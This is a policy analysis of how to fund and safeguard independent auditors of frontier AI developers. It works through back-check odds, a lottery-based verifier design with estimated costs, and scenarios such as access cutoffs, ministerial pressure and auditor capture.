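If Illinois's annual audits covered five developers and someone repeated a fifth of the audits, that would be one back-check a year. If 10% of reports were false, it would take 29 years to have a 95% chance of finding a false one. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would require an assessment every six months, which would shorten that time to about 15 years.

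A clean record is therefore weak evidence. If 45% of a verifier's reports were false, five random back-checks would all come out clean about 5% of the time. The formula also assumes that a back-check always detects a false report. If it does so only half the time, the chance that five back-checks find a problem when 10% of reports are false falls from 41% to 23%.

Back-checks can still deter cheating. If someone redoes the checks behind a random fifth of all reports, each false report has a 20% chance of being selected, whether there are five reports a year or 5,000. But with only five a year, outsiders would need decades of results to learn whether the deterrent worked.

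The simplest remedy is for a second team to repeat all five audits. The formula describes a large pool of reports, but a team that repeats every audit will recheck any false report. At the January 2026 estimate of $1 million for an AAL-2 audit, this would cost about $5 million a year instead of $1 million.

Checkers can also sample individual findings instead of whole reports. Five reports with 20 findings each would provide 100 findings to choose from, but errors in the same report probably share a cause, so checking these findings would reveal less than checking 100 unrelated ones. Kalkar and colleagues suggest hiding simulated cases in evaluators' routine work. For an AI verifier, a simulated case could be a model deliberately trained to conceal a dangerous ability. The company would have to help disguise it as a real product.

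### An illustrative design

The following draft illustrates a hypothetical body covering five large developers. The costs of its smaller parts are guesses.

| Part | Rule | Assumed cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Levy | By law, each developer pays in advance for its own audits and a fifth of the other costs | None beyond the costs below |
| Verifiers | A lottery assigns two of six recognised verifiers to each developer every year, and each writes its conclusions before seeing the other's | $10 million for ten audits |
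| Recogniser | A panel that neither ministers nor companies appoint judges only whether each verifier is independent | $1 million |
| Arbiter | A neutral arbiter rules on disputed redactions and refusals of access within ten working days | $800,000 |
| Deposit | Custodians in three countries hold sealed copies of each full report | $200,000 |

The total is $12 million, or $2.4 million per developer. Kalkar and colleagues also propose a compulsory fund that assigns verifiers, but would put it inside the body that designates verifiers, under separate governance. The draft keeps the fund completely separate from the recogniser so that nobody can capture both at once.

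Suppose two of the six verifiers are lenient. A company that chose its own verifier could always pick a lenient one. If a lottery assigned one verifier, the company would get a lenient one a third of the time. If it assigned two, only one of the 15 possible pairs would have two lenient verifiers, so the chance would be about 7%. Across five separate draws, there is still a 29% chance that at least one developer gets that pair. The draft would be safer if a third team repeated part of the work.

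The custodians could be law firms or universities. The search for them could start in the ten members of the international network of AI institutes, which have some technical expertise. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The institutes would be poor custodians, because their governments could read the reports. The verifier could encrypt each report and split the key so that any two custodians could open it together but none could open it alone.

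Each of the six events below tests a different part of the draft. Anyone can also use them to test an existing verifier by asking which clause of which document would decide the outcome of each event.

### The largest payer leaves

A company could leave by going bankrupt, moving abroad or giving up frontier development. The fund would lose $2.4 million but save the $2 million it spends on auditing that company. The other four companies would each pay $100,000 more to cover the difference. Fact-checkers that relied on Meta had no similar arrangement to cover lost funding.

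The draft fails if the legislature repeals the levy, because every verifier would lose this income at once. A reserve of one year's budget would give them time to find other funders. It would cost $12 million, which would require a single payment of $2.4 million from each developer.

Putting the money in a trust would make it harder for a later government to take. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, according to Kalkar and colleagues, and the trustees must agree before anyone ends a board member's contract. But the trust still needs new money from Meta periodically, so a reserve can only delay the effect of a funding cut.

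### A company cuts off access after a bad finding

Suppose one verifier reports that a company broke its release rule, and the company locks out that verifier's assessors. The verifier keeps its fee and can publish what it has learned. The second verifier still has access, and the fund can draw a replacement for the first, so the company gains little unless it locks out both.

If it does, the draft depends on a court to enforce the duty of access, and the company could release a new model while the case continued. A fine would have to be large to prevent this. Sixty days of fines at the Great American AI Act's maximum of $1 million a day would cost Anthropic only about eight hours' revenue.

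A better fix would automatically label the company's new safety claims "unverified" until access resumed, and set fines as a share of revenue. The fund would also need money for lawyers. Setting aside $1 million a year would add $200,000 to each developer's levy.

### A minister demands that a report be withdrawn

Under the draft, the minister has no power over the report. If the report is already public, copies will exist in other countries, and the second verifier's report may contain much the same findings.

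The draft design is much weaker before a report is published. A minister could classify the findings and threaten to prosecute the assessors, who live in the country and have families there. Storing copies abroad would not protect the assessors. Export controls might also make it illegal to send the full report to a foreign custodian without a licence, and the government could then decide which reports were stored abroad.

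One repair is to prepare a second version without dangerous technical details and deposit it abroad before the government sees the report. This might take a few days' work per report. The law should also require a minister who wants to stop a report to ask a court. The court could hear the secret parts in private but would have to announce that the minister had made the request. This would cost little, but it requires a legislature willing to limit its own government.

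Sometimes a verifier should withdraw its own report. If auditors discover after publication that a conflict of interest would have changed their report, GAO requires them to tell the people relying on it, remove it from their website and post a notice. They then decide whether to redo the work. An AI verifier should leave the report online with a prominent warning instead of removing it, because a company or minister could otherwise get a report taken down by inventing a conflict.

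### The licence is suspended

Under the draft, anyone can verify AI claims without a licence, but only recognised verifiers can enter the lottery. A verifier that lost recognition would therefore lose all its income from the fund, an average of about $1.7 million a year, and a small nonprofit might close before it won an appeal.

Suspensions could also change the odds in the lottery. If a captured recogniser suspended one of the four strict verifiers, the chance of drawing both lenient ones would rise from 7% to 10%. Suspending two would raise it to 17%. The danger is greater when a law keeps the pool small. Connecticut's pilot programme, which became law in May 2026, allows at most five approved verifiers, according to Kalkar and colleagues.

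The recogniser should have to publish its reasons and let the verifier finish its current audits. An appeal body should decide within 90 days, and the verifier should stay in the lottery until it does, unless there is strong evidence of fraud. Six months' reserves for all six verifiers would cost about $5 million. None of this would help if the state also required a licence that it could suspend, as California will be able to do with its register of auditors.

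### Key staff join the company they checked

If a verifier's lead assessor takes a job at the company, the second verifier's report still stands, but the draft has no rule against the move. A clause in the assessor's contract forbidding it might not help in California, which generally refuses to enforce agreements that stop people from changing jobs.

The accountants' code puts the burden on the audit firm instead. If a lead auditor of a listed company becomes one of its directors or senior finance staff, the firm generally no longer counts as independent until the company has issued accounts covering at least 12 months that the auditor did not help to audit. An equivalent rule for AI could exclude the verifier from that company's audits for a year. But a company could then get rid of a strict verifier by hiring its lead auditor.

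It would be safer to keep the verifier in the lottery, remove the departing assessor's closest colleagues from that company's audits, and have another team redo the assessor's last report. Redoing the report would cost about $1 million. If the law made whoever hired the assessor pay for this, the company would bear the cost and have less reason to make such job offers.

### A model that passed causes harm

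Investigators could read the deposited reports to see what both verifiers knew. The harm alone would not prove that either verifier had been dishonest or careless, because an AAL-2 audit can miss dangerous abilities even if the auditors do everything right. The company might also have changed the model after the audit. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold, and the draft should include such a rule.

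If two verifiers each miss a certain danger 30% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it 9% of the time. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the figure could be close to 30%. After an accident, the fund should pay a new team about $4 million to retest the other developers' models with different methods. Kalkar and colleagues propose a protected reserve for this work that neither the companies nor the original verifiers could block.

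The draft does not settle who compensates the victims when a small verifier cannot. The Great American AI Act's remedy goes too far, because it would protect verifiers from lawsuits for anything short of wilful misconduct. Under that rule, TÜV Rheinland would have escaped liability for missing the fraud at PIP, since the French courts found it negligent, not dishonest. The levy could instead buy insurance that covers negligence up to a fixed amount. Nobody has enough experience of AI accidents to price that insurance reliably, so this is the only proposed change to the draft whose cost is largely unknown.
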